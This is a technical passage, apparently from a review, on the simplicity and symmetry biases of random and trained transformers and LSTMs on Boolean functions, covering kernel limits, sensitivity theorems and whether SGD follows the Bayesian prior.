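Dividing by d makes every score go to zero if the query and key weights are independent, so attention becomes global average pooling. In a one-layer network that attends directly to sums of bit and position vectors, the position vectors add the same constant to every string's average. The output therefore depends only on the number of ones, and the network cannot compute a dictator function.

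In random transformers with Xavier weights, by contrast, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so each head gives more weight to some positions than to others. These differences average out within each network when there are infinitely many heads, but practical transformers have only 1 to 128, according to Sakai and colleagues. The Gaussian limits therefore understate how much more a network with few heads can depend on some bits than on others.

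The infinite-head kernel also contains averages of softmax weights that have no closed form. Hron and colleagues mostly avoided these by using the raw scores as attention weights, which is called linear attention. They also found that position information improved predictions in the infinite limit, at least on images. On CIFAR-10, their best attention kernel reached 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 77.9 percent for global average pooling, both on top of convolutional layers.

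### A bias towards permutation symmetry

In *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) used the infinite-head limit to argue that transformers favour functions that stay the same when the tokens are reordered. Their network has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, without residual connections or layer normalization. The weights are the same at every position, and the position vectors are independent draws from one distribution. Reordering two strings in the same way therefore leaves the covariance between the network's outputs on them unchanged, as long as the last token stays in place, because the network reads its output there.

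As with rotations in convolutional networks without pooling, this symmetry belongs to the prior and not to each random network.

Three bits, written as +1 and −1, are enough to show how the symmetry affects learning. The linear part of a random network's output before the threshold is c1x1 + c2x2 + c3x3. By symmetry, the three coefficients have the same variance a, and each pair has the same covariance b. These linear functions split into two families:

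- The sum x1 + x2 + x3 has variance a + 2b along its direction.
- The differences, such as x1 − x2 and x2 − x3, span two directions, and the variance along each is a − b.

For n bits, the sum has variance a + (n − 1)b, and each of the n − 1 directions of difference has variance a − b. These variances are the kernel's eigenvalues. Reordering the bits turns differences into other differences but never into the sum, so the sum and the differences form separate families. A family that cannot be split further in this way is called an irreducible representation.

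An eigenvalue λ determines how many examples a Gaussian process needs to learn the corresponding part of a target. After N examples with noise variance σ², it has learned a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/N) of that part, which reaches one half at N = σ²/λ. If the eigenvalues add up to 1, the n − 1 equal eigenvalues for the differences can be at most 1/(n − 1) each, so learning a difference takes at least about (n − 1)σ² examples. Families that involve k bits at a time have on the order of n^k members, so learning one member takes at least on the order of n^k examples. The sum is the only member of its family, so symmetry sets no such minimum for it.

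#### The size of the preference

For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues give a formula for the kernel from which one can calculate these eigenvalues. Without the terms for the last token, the kernel is proportional to

n²/2 + 2n + ½(sum of x_i)(sum of y_i) + (sum of x_i y_i)

Each coefficient has variance 3/2 and each pair has covariance 1/2, so the eigenvalues are n/2 + 1 for the sum and 1 for each difference. The table gives the resulting shares of the output's variance, averaged over all strings.

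| Part of the output | Directions | Share at 7 bits | Share at 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 78.6% | 97.2% |
| Sum of the bits | 1 | 9.2% | 0.95% |
| Each difference | 1 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| All differences together | n − 1 | 12.2% | 1.9% |

With 100-bit inputs, learning a difference between bits takes 51 times as many examples as learning their sum. But there are 99 independent differences, and together they have about twice the variance of the sum. The non-constant part of a typical random network is therefore far from symmetric, even though the bias toward symmetric functions is strong relative to any single difference.

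The constant function's eigenvalue accounts for most of the sum of the eigenvalues. According to *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), when the largest eigenvalue does this, a typical random network looks like a function from that eigenvalue's family. By this rule, most random networks of this kind should be constant or nearly constant on 100-bit strings.

### Tests of the symmetry prediction

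Lavie and colleagues tested their theory on strings produced by alternating between two biased coins, with new biases drawn for each string. The network had to predict the probability of the next bit. Reordering the bits in odd positions among themselves, or those in even positions, doesn't change the probability of a string, so the data have most of the symmetry that the theory requires.

With linear attention, the theory predicted that the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to string length, and exact Gaussian-process calculations agreed. The target belonged entirely to the symmetric families, but two of the six relevant eigenvalues still fell as 1/n, so symmetry allows a large eigenvalue but does not guarantee one.

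Softmax attention came closer to the best case. In the measured kernel, the symmetric eigenvalues stayed roughly constant as string length n grew, while those for the differences fell as 1/n, the slowest decline the symmetry permits. The number of examples a network with softmax attention needs to learn this target should therefore not grow with n. A fully connected network needs a number proportional to n because it has the same eigenvalue for all n linear functions.

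A finite network with linear attention, trained on 8,000 strings by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, made predictions that closely matched those of the Gaussian process. The coin biases in training ranged from 0 to 0.4, but the predictions also matched closely outside that range and became slightly worse only around 0.8. This is good evidence that the limit describes a small one-layer network, but it is not evidence about deep transformers.

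Lavie and colleagues found that WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is approximately symmetric under reordering of tokens, even though natural language depends on word order. The correlations between pairs of tokens had nearly the same structure for all the differences between positions that they sampled, and a different structure for the sum over positions. They did not check correlations among three or more tokens. The set of all 2^n Boolean strings is exactly symmetric, so no such check is necessary for Boolean functions.

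### Seven bits without position information

Without position vectors, the symmetry applies to every function the network can compute. Every layer of an encoder treats all positions alike, so reordering the bits reorders their internal vectors in the same way and leaves the vector at the classification symbol unchanged. The output therefore depends only on the number of ones, whatever the depth and weights.

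Seven bits contain between 0 and 7 ones, and the encoder gives a single output, 0 or 1, for each of these eight counts. It can therefore compute at most 2^8 = 256 of the 2^128 functions. Parity, majority, AND and the two constant functions are among them. No dictator function is, because 1000000 and 0100000 contain the same number of ones. Apart from the constants, each of the 256 functions depends on all seven bits, because a function that ignored any one bit would give the same output for k ones as for k + 1 ones, for every k, and would be constant.

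The restriction doesn't hold for decoder-only transformers with two or more layers. The first layer's output vector at each position depends only on the bits up to that position, so the next layer can use the order of the bits even without position vectors.

Choosing uniformly among the 256 functions would give parity a probability of 1/256. The expected normalized sensitivity would be 0.5, the same as for a uniform choice among all 2^128 functions. Individual values would vary about ten times as much. Permutation symmetry alone therefore produces no bias towards low sensitivity.

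Averaging does produce such a bias. Suppose the encoder attends equally to all seven bits and has no feed-forward layer. If p is the fraction of ones, the encoder's output before the threshold is (1 − p)A + pB, where A and B are independent Gaussian random variables. As p rises from 0 to 1, this expression changes sign at most once. Half of these networks compute a constant function, about 9 percent compute majority or its complement, and none compute parity, which needs seven changes of sign. Their expected normalized sensitivity is 0.08. Adding a wide feed-forward layer with ReLUs makes parity possible, but to compute it the output must still change sign each time the number of ones increases by one.

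### Symmetric functions and sparse functions

Lavie and colleagues suggest that their theory can explain the simplicity bias that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured in transformers. The theory can explain only part of that bias, because a bias towards permutation symmetry favours different functions from a bias towards low sensitivity. For example, a dictator function has low sensitivity even though it treats one bit differently from all the others, and parity is completely symmetric but has the highest possible sensitivity.

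The Fourier expansion makes the conflict precise. For seven-bit inputs, the table shows how the parities of a given number of bits split into families, and how much of a single parity's squared weight lies in the fully symmetric part.

| Bits in the parity | Number of such parities | Sizes of the families | Fully symmetric share of one parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 or 6 | 7 | 1, 6 | 14% |
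| 2 or 5 | 21 | 1, 6, 14 | 5% |
| 3 or 4 | 35 | 1, 6, 14, 14 | 3% |

Parity of all seven bits has the same symmetry as a constant function, and parity of six bits has the same symmetry as a dictator. Six-sevenths of FIRST lies in the differences, so learning most of it takes at least on the order of n examples. For a parity of k chosen bits, with k much smaller than n, the minimum is on the order of n^k, but full parity has no such minimum.

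Low sensitivity has to be explained by a second preference, for parities of few bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a function's sensitivity is polynomially related to the degree of its Fourier expansion, which is the number of bits in the expansion's largest parity. Linear attention with a linear feed-forward layer has an extreme form of this preference, since its kernel gives no variance to parities of two or more of the preceding bits. Together, the two preferences favour functions such as majority, which is symmetric and has most of its Fourier weight on single bits. They favour sparse functions less clearly, because a function that depends on only a few of its input bits may have a low degree but is never symmetric unless it is constant.

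All these calculations let the width grow while the string length stays fixed. Kövér and colleagues instead study long strings and a fixed network, in theorems covered in the next section.

### Gates and memory in recurrent networks

Theory on recurrent networks has concentrated on how long an early input continues to affect the network. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2018) tracks how similar a network's hidden vectors are on two input sequences. It uses mean-field theory, which replaces the individual units of a very wide network with averages over all of them.

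Suppose two input sequences differ at one early step and agree afterwards. Once the difference between the hidden vectors is small, its squared size is multiplied by a factor χ at every step. If χ is below 1, the difference decays over about −1/ln χ steps. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic and the difference grows. A plain tanh network can preserve a small difference for a long time only if the spread of its weights makes χ almost exactly 1. Even then, further differences between the inputs erase the effect of the first one.

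Gates remove this limit. Chen and colleagues studied a network in which a single set of gates mixes the old hidden vector with the new input. A large positive gate bias keeps most of the old vector, which brings χ close to 1 whatever the inputs are. They tested the predicted memory times by training networks to classify a handwritten digit shown at the first step, followed by 10 to 1,000 steps of noise. When each step had its own weights, as the theory assumes, training succeeded up to roughly the predicted number of steps. The overall pattern was the same with shared weights, though the numbers differed.

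Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, extended the theory to standard gated networks. Their formula for χ is simplest in the peephole LSTM, a variant whose gates read the memory vector directly:

χ = E[f²] + σ_f² E[c² f′²] + σ_i² E[i′² r²] + σ_r² E[i² r′²]

The gates f and i scale the old memory c and the new candidates r, and a prime marks the slope of the function that produces each value. The σ² terms measure the spread of the recurrent weights. If these weights are tiny, only the first term remains, and the bias of the forget gate f sets the memory time:

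| Forget-gate bias | Gate value | χ | Memory time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 75 |

#### Recency and sensitivity

The formula also gives estimates of χ for the weight schemes of Bhattamishra and colleagues. With Xavier weights, zero biases and inputs of unit variance, χ is about 0.46. The difference caused by flipping one bit then shrinks by about a third at each step, to about 2 percent of its original size after ten steps. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, χ is about 13 at width 64, so the network is strongly chaotic.

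With Xavier weights, these values support the earlier suggestion that an LSTM responds mainly to the last few bits, so its normalized sensitivity should fall roughly as 1/n. With very large weights, they imply that an early bit should matter about as much as a late one. In the limit of infinitely large weights, the predicted correlation between the two final memory vectors is about 0.23, so a single early flip has a more than 40 percent chance of changing the output.

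Both predictions agree with the measured difference between the schemes, and the second also fits the high sensitivity of large-weight LSTMs at 200 bits. The estimate for large weights is less reliable because it assumes new weights at every step, and Chen and colleagues found that this assumption becomes less accurate deep in the chaotic regime. The predicted decline with length under Xavier weights has not been tested, because the experiments on length used the uniform scheme.

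### Missing theory for LSTMs

Mean-field theory describes how long an input bit affects an LSTM, but not which Boolean functions the LSTM computes. Gilboa and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs with a constant correlation between the two sequences, but two bit strings agree at some steps and differ at others. The memory vector of a standard LSTM also has no closed-form distribution, so they estimated it by repeated sampling.

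Yang's theorem guarantees that a wide LSTM has a kernel, but the accompanying code covers simple recurrent networks, GRUs and transformers, not LSTMs. A literature search found no calculation of the LSTM kernel on Boolean inputs. The variance the kernel gives each parity is therefore unknown, as are the probabilities of individual functions in the wide limit.

For seven-bit inputs, the kernel has only 8,256 distinct entries, one for each pair of strings, including each string paired with itself. Averaging over random wide LSTMs would estimate them all well. Comparing the resulting prior with direct samples from narrow LSTMs would show whether the high rate of parity depends on a small hidden size.

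## Theorems about random transformers on long inputs

Unlike the kernel calculations, the theorems about long inputs cover transformers of ordinary width. But they hold only for strings above some length, and how much we can learn from them about random transformers on 7, 20 or 100 bits depends on that length. In this section, sensitivity is a number of bits, from 0 to n.

### One bit among many

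Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a soft-attention transformer without layer normalization, changing one symbol in a string of n symbols changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the weights and the number of layers.

The proof goes layer by layer. Flipping a bit changes the vector at its own position by a fixed amount and affects other positions only through attention. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, softmax gives no position a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1), so every other vector changes by an amount of order 1/n. The next layer averages these small changes, the average is again of order 1/n, and further layers increase only the constant.

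The same argument works for other networks of fixed depth that combine their inputs smoothly, such as the one-dimensional convolutions with average pooling that Hahn mentions. It doesn't work for recurrent networks, which take more steps as the string gets longer and can keep a running parity at any length.

This limit affects parity most because flipping any bit changes the correct answer. Hahn considered a transformer that predicts the next symbol of a string that may end only after an even number of ones. Two strings that differ in one bit require different predictions, but the transformer makes nearly the same prediction for both. As the strings get longer, its predictions become no better than those of a model that ignores the string.

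The constant e^(2A) can be very large. If scores go up to 5, it is about 22,000, so the limit on attention weights has no effect until the string is longer than that.

Hahn's theorem for hard attention excludes a different set of functions. For any hard-attention transformer, one can fix a small share of the input bits, say 10 percent, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with n. This rules out parity on long strings. It also rules out majority, because the 90 percent of bits left free can still decide the majority either way. It does not rule out FIRST or AND, since fixing one bit can determine their output.

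But c grows extremely fast with depth. Even with the smallest constants Hahn's proof could allow, c is 3 for one layer, 27 for two and 3.6 billion for three. Hahn points out that the results are asymptotic, and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that computes parity perfectly up to that length.

### Layer normalization as an amplifier

If changing one input bit shifted a transformer's output by only order 1/n, even FIRST would be difficult, because it depends on a single bit. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed transformers that recognize parity and FIRST with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalization to bring the probability of the correct answer as close to 1 as desired.

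Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε = 0 and the entries differ only by amounts of order 1/n, the divisor is also of order 1/n, so normalization brings the differences back to order 1 however large n is. A common setting, ε = 10^−5, limits this amplification to a factor of 316 per normalization.

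Hahn and Rofin worked out how much amplification a sensitive function needs. They define the "blowup" of a string by taking the largest normalization factor at any position in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying the results over all layers. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer, they proved that

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n

where C depends on the architecture and the weights. For parity, the average sensitivity is n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. A transformer with fixed weights therefore needs more and more amplification to compute parity as strings get longer. The inequality requires no such growth for FIRST, whose average sensitivity is 1, or for majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as √n. Majority does need growing amplification on or near strings with almost equally many zeros and ones, according to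 a version of the result for individual strings.

The inequality is weak at practical lengths because C contains the factor e^(4Ds), where D is the network's width and s is the sum of the sizes of the matrices that produce the attention scores in all layers after the first. Even with D = 64 and s = 0.1, this factor is about 10^11. For parity on 100 bits, the first term on the right is only 4.7, so the inequality holds without any amplification.

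#### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem gives a lower bound on the sharpness of a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 on every string. They define sharpness as the squared change in output when the weights move a small distance ρ, averaged over all strings and directions of movement. If D is more than 12 times the number of layers, the limit of the sharpness is at least the limit of the ratio of average sensitivity to n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with D. Here n goes to infinity first, and then ρ goes to 0.

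For parity, the lower limit is close to 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. Even a tiny change to the weights therefore ruins the network's ability to compute parity once the strings are long enough, because strong amplification requires vectors with almost equal entries, and a random change to the weights nearly always spreads those entries apart. For FIRST and majority, the lower limit is 0.

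Hahn and Rofin conclude that highly sensitive transformers occupy only a small volume of weight space, and offer this as the explanation for the low sensitivity that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured in random transformers. The theorem suggests a mechanism, but it doesn't estimate that volume at 20 bits and has no counterpart for LSTMs, so it explains only the transformer side of the measured difference between the architectures.

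Their experiments show the predicted pattern at much shorter lengths than the theorem covers. They trained transformer encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits, discarded the runs that failed to fit the function, and measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

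Random ten-bit functions lack parity's regular structure. When transformers trained on part of such a function's truth table filled in the rest, the completed function was less sensitive than the original. New transformers trained on the completed tables had lower sharpness than those trained on the original functions.

The difficulty disappears if the transformer writes down intermediate results (the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on), because each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Sharpness remained low for transformers trained this way even at lengths of around 300.

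The theorems apply to encoders with a single output. They describe the loss around a solution, and Hahn and Rofin note that this doesn't determine the path training takes.

### Recognition with a margin

Kövér and colleagues study random weights directly. Their network is a soft-attention encoder with L layers, width D and M parameters (weights and biases). It reads a bit string followed by an end symbol and computes a number T from the final vector at that symbol.

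They classify the string as 1 if T is at least ξ and as 0 if T is at most −ξ, where ξ is a fixed positive margin. Strings with T between −ξ and ξ remain unclassified. A network recognizes a function at length n if it classifies all 2^n strings correctly.

This is stricter than the test in the earlier sections' experiments, which use only the sign of the output. Suppose T is the average of the bits, with ones written as +1 and zeros as −1. Its sign gives the majority for every string of odd length n. But T is ±1/n on the most evenly split strings, so with a margin of 0.1 the network fails to recognize majority when n is 11 or more. At 10,001 bits it leaves nearly all strings unclassified.

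### The influence bound

The main tool is a limit on how much one bit can affect the output, which Kövér and colleagues adapted from Hahn and Rofin. Let x′ be the string x with one bit flipped, and let β be the blowup. Then

change in the final vector at the end symbol ≤ C × β(x) × β(x′) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the architecture and the size of the weights. To move a string from one class to the other, a flip has to change T by at least 2ξ.

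When ε is positive, the blowup can't exceed (1 + 1/√ε)^L, so the right-hand side is at most a constant divided by n, and beyond some length no single flip can move T across the margin. Flipping one bit at a time can turn any string into any other, so a network that classifies every string at such a length gives them all the same class. This holds for every choice of weights within a bounded region, not just for random ones, and it rules out FIRST and majority as well as parity.

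Practical transformers use a positive ε, but the guarantee applies only to strings far longer than those used in practice. With ε = 10^−5 and six layers, the limit on the product of the two blowups is about 10^30. The bound would therefore take effect only for strings longer than 10^30 bits, even if C and the size of the readout weights did not raise that threshold further.

Kövér and colleagues also limit the number of functions that such transformers can recognize at any one length. Two networks that recognize different functions must have weights at least some minimum distance apart, because nearby weights give nearly the same output on every string. A bounded region has room for only so many separated points, so the number of functions is at most

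(1 + C′ × diameter / ξ)^M

where the diameter is that of the allowed region of weight space, and C′ measures how fast the output can change with the weights. The limit doesn't depend on n, and for short strings it is no restriction. With a million parameters, and a bracket equal to only 2, it allows 2^1,000,000 functions, which is more than the number of Boolean functions of 19 bits.

### Random weights without the stabilizing constant

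When ε = 0, some choices of weights amplify without limit, as the construction for parity requires. Kövér and colleagues show that random weights almost never do so on a given string.

Each layer adds a vector of D biases just before normalization. Suppose the biases are independent and uniform between −ρ and ρ, and everything computed before them is fixed. The probability that the resulting entries have a standard deviation below η is at most about (√D × η/ρ)^(D−1), since all D entries must be close together. With D = 64, ρ = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound is below 10^−60. Normalization in a wide network is therefore very unlikely to amplify its input more than a hundredfold at any particular position.

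The rest of the proof has four steps:

1. Choose a number ζ between 2L/(D − 1) and 1, and allow each layer an amplification of up to n^(ζ/(2L)). The probability that some layer exceeds this limit, on a string x or on any of k chosen neighbours of x, is at most a constant times (k + 1) × n^(1 − (D−1)ζ/(2L)).
2. If no layer exceeds it, the two blowups multiply to something of order n^ζ. By the influence bound, flipping any of the k bits changes the output by an amount of order n^(ζ−1), which goes to 0 as n grows.
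3. Once this change is smaller than 2ξ, none of the k flips can move the string from one class to the other. With k = n, the string has sensitivity 0.
4. Apply this to many strings at once, and add up the probabilities of failure. If their sum over all lengths is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma from probability theory implies that a random network almost surely fails at only finitely many lengths.

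The result is that, for weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region, almost every transformer has at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have volume zero in weight space.

Step 3 assumes the network classifies both strings. Under the sign rule, a small change in T could still change the output if T were very close to 0. But if the output bias is random and spread out, the probability that T is that close to 0 also shrinks as the input gets longer. So a given long string should usually have sensitivity 0 under the sign rule too.

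### Which functions the theorem excludes

If a function has fewer sensitivity-0 strings than the theorem guarantees, almost no transformer can recognize it. Parity, sparse parities and FIRST have none, because on every string flipping some bit changes their output. Almost every choice of weights therefore fails to recognize these functions once the strings are long enough. The result for FIRST is new, because its average sensitivity is only 1, which is too low for an argument from average sensitivity to exclude it.

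This argument does not apply to majority, which is sensitive only on strings split almost evenly between 0s and 1s. The share of such strings falls roughly as 1/√n, so nearly all of the 2^n strings have sensitivity 0, and 2^n eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The argument also does not apply to the majority of three chosen bits, because those bits are all equal in a quarter of all strings, which therefore have sensitivity 0.

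Kövér and colleagues compare this with a function picked uniformly from all Boolean functions. Each string has sensitivity 0 with probability 2^−n, so on average one of the 2^n strings does. The number of such strings approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the function has at least one with probability about 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. For a random transformer, this probability is 1 at large enough lengths.

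The difference between 0.63 and 1 is small, but the theorem also guarantees more such strings as inputs get longer. With D = 64 and L = 6, for example, the formula gives ten strings at 10,000 bits. The probability that a uniformly chosen function has ten or more is about 1 in 9 million.

#### The conjecture about majority

Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that recognize majority at every length has positive volume. They support this with experiments in which transformers reliably learned majority at 100 bits. They leave open whether having many sensitivity-0 strings makes a function learnable in general.

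The paper's own proof contradicts the conjecture for most network sizes. For each length, we can pick one evenly split string and one bit whose flip changes its majority, and apply steps 1 and 2 to that flip. The probability that the flip changes the output by 2ξ or more is at most of order n^(1 − (D−1)ζ/(2L)), which goes to 0 if D − 1 is greater than 2L. Weights that recognize majority at every length must produce such a change at every length, so their volume is at most each of these bounds and is therefore zero.

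The conjecture can hold only if D is at most 2L + 1, which is 13 for a network with six layers, or if the margin or the weights may change with length. The network that averages its bits gives the intuition. An output bias slightly different from 0 moves its cutoff slightly away from one half, so the network makes mistakes on evenly split strings once 1/n is smaller than the error in the bias.

The same argument applies to any function that is not constant at all large lengths, because flipping a single bit of some input changes such a function's output. The contrast between FIRST and majority therefore comes from counting sensitivity-0 strings, not from a difference between zero and positive volume.

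### How long the strings must be

The theorem doesn't give the length at which it takes effect, but its formula implies a minimum, because a network can't have more than 2^n strings of sensitivity 0. The table gives the exponent and this minimum for several network sizes in the range Kövér and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Width D | Layers L | Exponent | Length below which the bound exceeds 2^n |
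|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | −1.25 | none, but the bound is below one string |
| 64 | 6 | 0.25 | none |
| 512 | 6 | 37.6 | about 310 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 80.3 | about 770 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 250.8 | about 2,880 |

Wider networks have a larger exponent, but the theorem applies to them only on longer inputs. At D = 512 and L = 6, it can't apply to the strings of up to 200 bits that Bhattamishra and colleagues used, or to the 100-bit strings of Kövér and colleagues. At D = 64 and L = 6, it can apply to shorter inputs, but the guarantee is weak, since 100^0.25 is only about 3. With six layers and a width of 60 or less, the exponent is negative.

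For wide networks, the result probably starts to hold at much longer strings than the table suggests. To reach an exponent of 37.6, the proof needs ζ above about 0.95, and the effect of flipping a bit then falls only as n^−0.047. If the constant multiplying that term were just ten times 2ξ, strings would need to be around 10^21 bits long. Excluding FIRST requires only one sensitivity-0 string, which allows a smaller ζ and a faster decline, but the constant still grows exponentially with the width and the size of the attention matrices.

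The theorem therefore can't account for the sensitivity profiles measured at 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the results are asymptotic and that the required length may exceed the input lengths used in practice. They expect to need different techniques to prove that the number of sensitivity-0 strings grows exponentially, as their measurements suggest.

### Volume at a fixed length

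The weights that compute parity at all long lengths at once have zero volume, but those that compute it at any single length can still have positive volume. Similarly, the interval from 0 to 1/n has positive length for every n, but only 0 belongs to all of these intervals.

If one setting of a transformer's weights computes parity at a given length, a whole region of weight space around it usually does too. There are finitely many strings of that length, and the output on each varies continuously with the weights except where layer normalization would divide by zero. If every output is clearly on the correct side of the threshold, a small enough change to the weights leaves them all there. Parity on seven bits therefore has a prior probability above zero in any transformer that can compute it with every output clearly on the correct side, provided the weight distribution covers that region.

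Steps 1 and 2 give an upper bound on that probability at a fixed length n, but the bound shrinks only as a power of n, at best roughly n^−4.25 with D = 64 and L = 6. A uniform choice among all Boolean functions draws parity with probability 2^(−2^n), which is far smaller. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random transformers compute parity less often than a uniform choice would. The search at five bits also left this open. The same bound applies to FIRST and majority, so it doesn't rank the three functions either.

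#### Which weight distributions the theorem covers

Drawing all weights and biases uniformly between −10 and 10 is one example of a uniform distribution over a bounded region. Xavier uniform initialization is another if the biases are random, but many implementations start the biases at 0. Networks with zero biases have volume zero in weight space, so a statement about almost every network need not hold for them. The proof also relies on random biases.

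For Gaussian weights, Kövér and colleagues prove the result only when each parameter has variance 1/(20M). The constant in the influence bound can grow as fast as e^(4M × r²), where r is the length of the vector of all parameters. The Gaussian density has to fall faster than this for the average of the constant to be finite.

This variance is far below that of any usual initialization scheme. In Kövér and colleagues' model, a network with width 256, six layers and one attention head per layer has about 2 million parameters. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.00016, compared with 0.0625 for Xavier normal initialization. Attention scores would then be practically 0, and every attention step would average almost equally over all positions. They believe the result also holds for a variance of 1/D, which would include Xavier normal initialization, but they haven't proved it.

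### Whether "unlearnable" follows

Kövér and colleagues call functions without sensitivity-0 strings provably "unlearnable". In a summary for general readers, they compare the weights that encode parity to a tiny valley that training cannot easily reach. The theorem is about random weights, so a conclusion about learnability requires a further argument about trained weights.

Their argument treats training as Bayesian inference, in which conditioning on training data can't give positive probability to a set that had probability zero under the prior. They acknowledge that real training isn't exactly Bayesian inference.

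A theorem about gradient descent gives a similar result without the Bayesian assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show that a training step can't compress a region of weight space with positive volume into a set of volume zero. So if the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, the weights after any finite number of steps have probability 0 of lying in any given set of volume zero.

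The two theorems don't combine directly. Nikolaou and colleagues assume smooth units such as tanh or GELU and a positive ε, whereas the theorem of Kövér and colleagues concerns ReLU units with ε = 0. With a positive ε, every choice of weights in a bounded region fails on long enough strings, so no argument about training is needed. Computers store weights with limited precision, so an actual training run could reach a set of volume zero.

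Parity and FIRST are therefore "unlearnable" only in the narrow sense that training with a positive ε and bounded weights, or with exact Bayesian inference, doesn't yield a single set of weights that recognizes either one with a fixed margin at all lengths. The same is true of majority for networks wider than 2L + 1.

The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer learning these functions at a given length. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, all the transformers trained on FIRST and majority learned them perfectly at 100 bits, while those trained on parity failed. Hahn and Rofin, however, fit transformers to parity at 25 bits, in 39 training runs. The theorem excludes both FIRST and parity on long enough strings, so it can't explain why transformers learned only one of them at 100 bits.

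## Whether training follows the prior

Training doesn't draw a network's weights at random, so results about random networks apply to trained ones only if training tends to find the functions that random networks often compute. The argument for this tendency combines probability theory with an assumption about gradient descent.

### From random weights to trained weights

Let S be a set of training examples, and let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all of them correctly. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a random network computes f, given that it fits S:

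P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

So if f is a million times as likely as g before training and both fit the examples, f is still a million times as likely afterwards.

The further assumption is that gradient descent arrives at each function with roughly this probability. Random sampling finds a function f in proportion to the volume of weights that compute it. For gradient descent, the relevant volume is that of the starting weights from which training leads to f, which could be very different. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that the second volume should roughly follow the first if the first varies by many orders of magnitude between functions. They compare this with RNA evolution, which tends to reach the shapes that are common among random sequences because it comes across them first.

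The relevant prior is the one set by the starting weights, which for LSTMs and transformers usually come from something close to Xavier initialization. The large difference in sensitivity that Bhattamishra and colleagues found between the two with weights drawn from a wide range is therefore weaker evidence about trained networks.

### Comparing the two probabilities

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption on two-class problems, mostly with images. They identified a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images. About 10^30 labellings of 100 images are possible, but a few come up often enough to count.

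To estimate the probability that training finds a function, they trained thousands to a million networks, each from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, then recorded the labels the network gave the test inputs. They estimated the Bayesian probability with the Gaussian process for very wide networks. For squared-error loss, they could sample from this process directly. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed expectation propagation, which is less accurate.

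The table shows the direct comparisons, all with squared error. The last two columns give the share of each distribution that belongs to functions found by both methods.

| Network and data | Error, trained | Error, Bayesian | Shared functions, trained | Shared functions, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, Fashion-MNIST | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
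| LSTM, film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, radar data | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% random labels | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

For the fully connected network on MNIST, 913 functions appeared in both samples, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods.

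#### Convolutional networks and pooling

The convolutional network had one layer of 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Mingard and colleagues trained it with and without max-pooling over 2 by 2 blocks between the two layers. They used 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The two probabilities were strongly correlated in both cases.

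Max-pooling reduced the average test error from 2.25 to 1.96 percent, a difference of only about 0.3 images on the 100-image test set. It also raised the probability of the lowest-error function found, which mislabelled one test image, in both the Gaussian process and trained networks. The change in architecture thus shifted the prior and the result of training in the same direction, but the evidence is one function on one test set. Pooling over small blocks also keeps most of the information about position, so the experiment doesn't test the much stronger effects of global pooling.

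The agreement for max-pooling with squared error is less informative than it looks in the table, because training and the Gaussian process both gave the same function, evidently one with two wrong labels, more than 99 percent of the time. This shows that the same function is most likely under both, but not that the other functions rank in the same order.

#### LSTMs

The LSTM classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, with 45,000 reviews in the training set and 50 in the test set. Mingard and colleagues describe the correlation as reasonable, but the shared functions made up less of the probability than they did for images.

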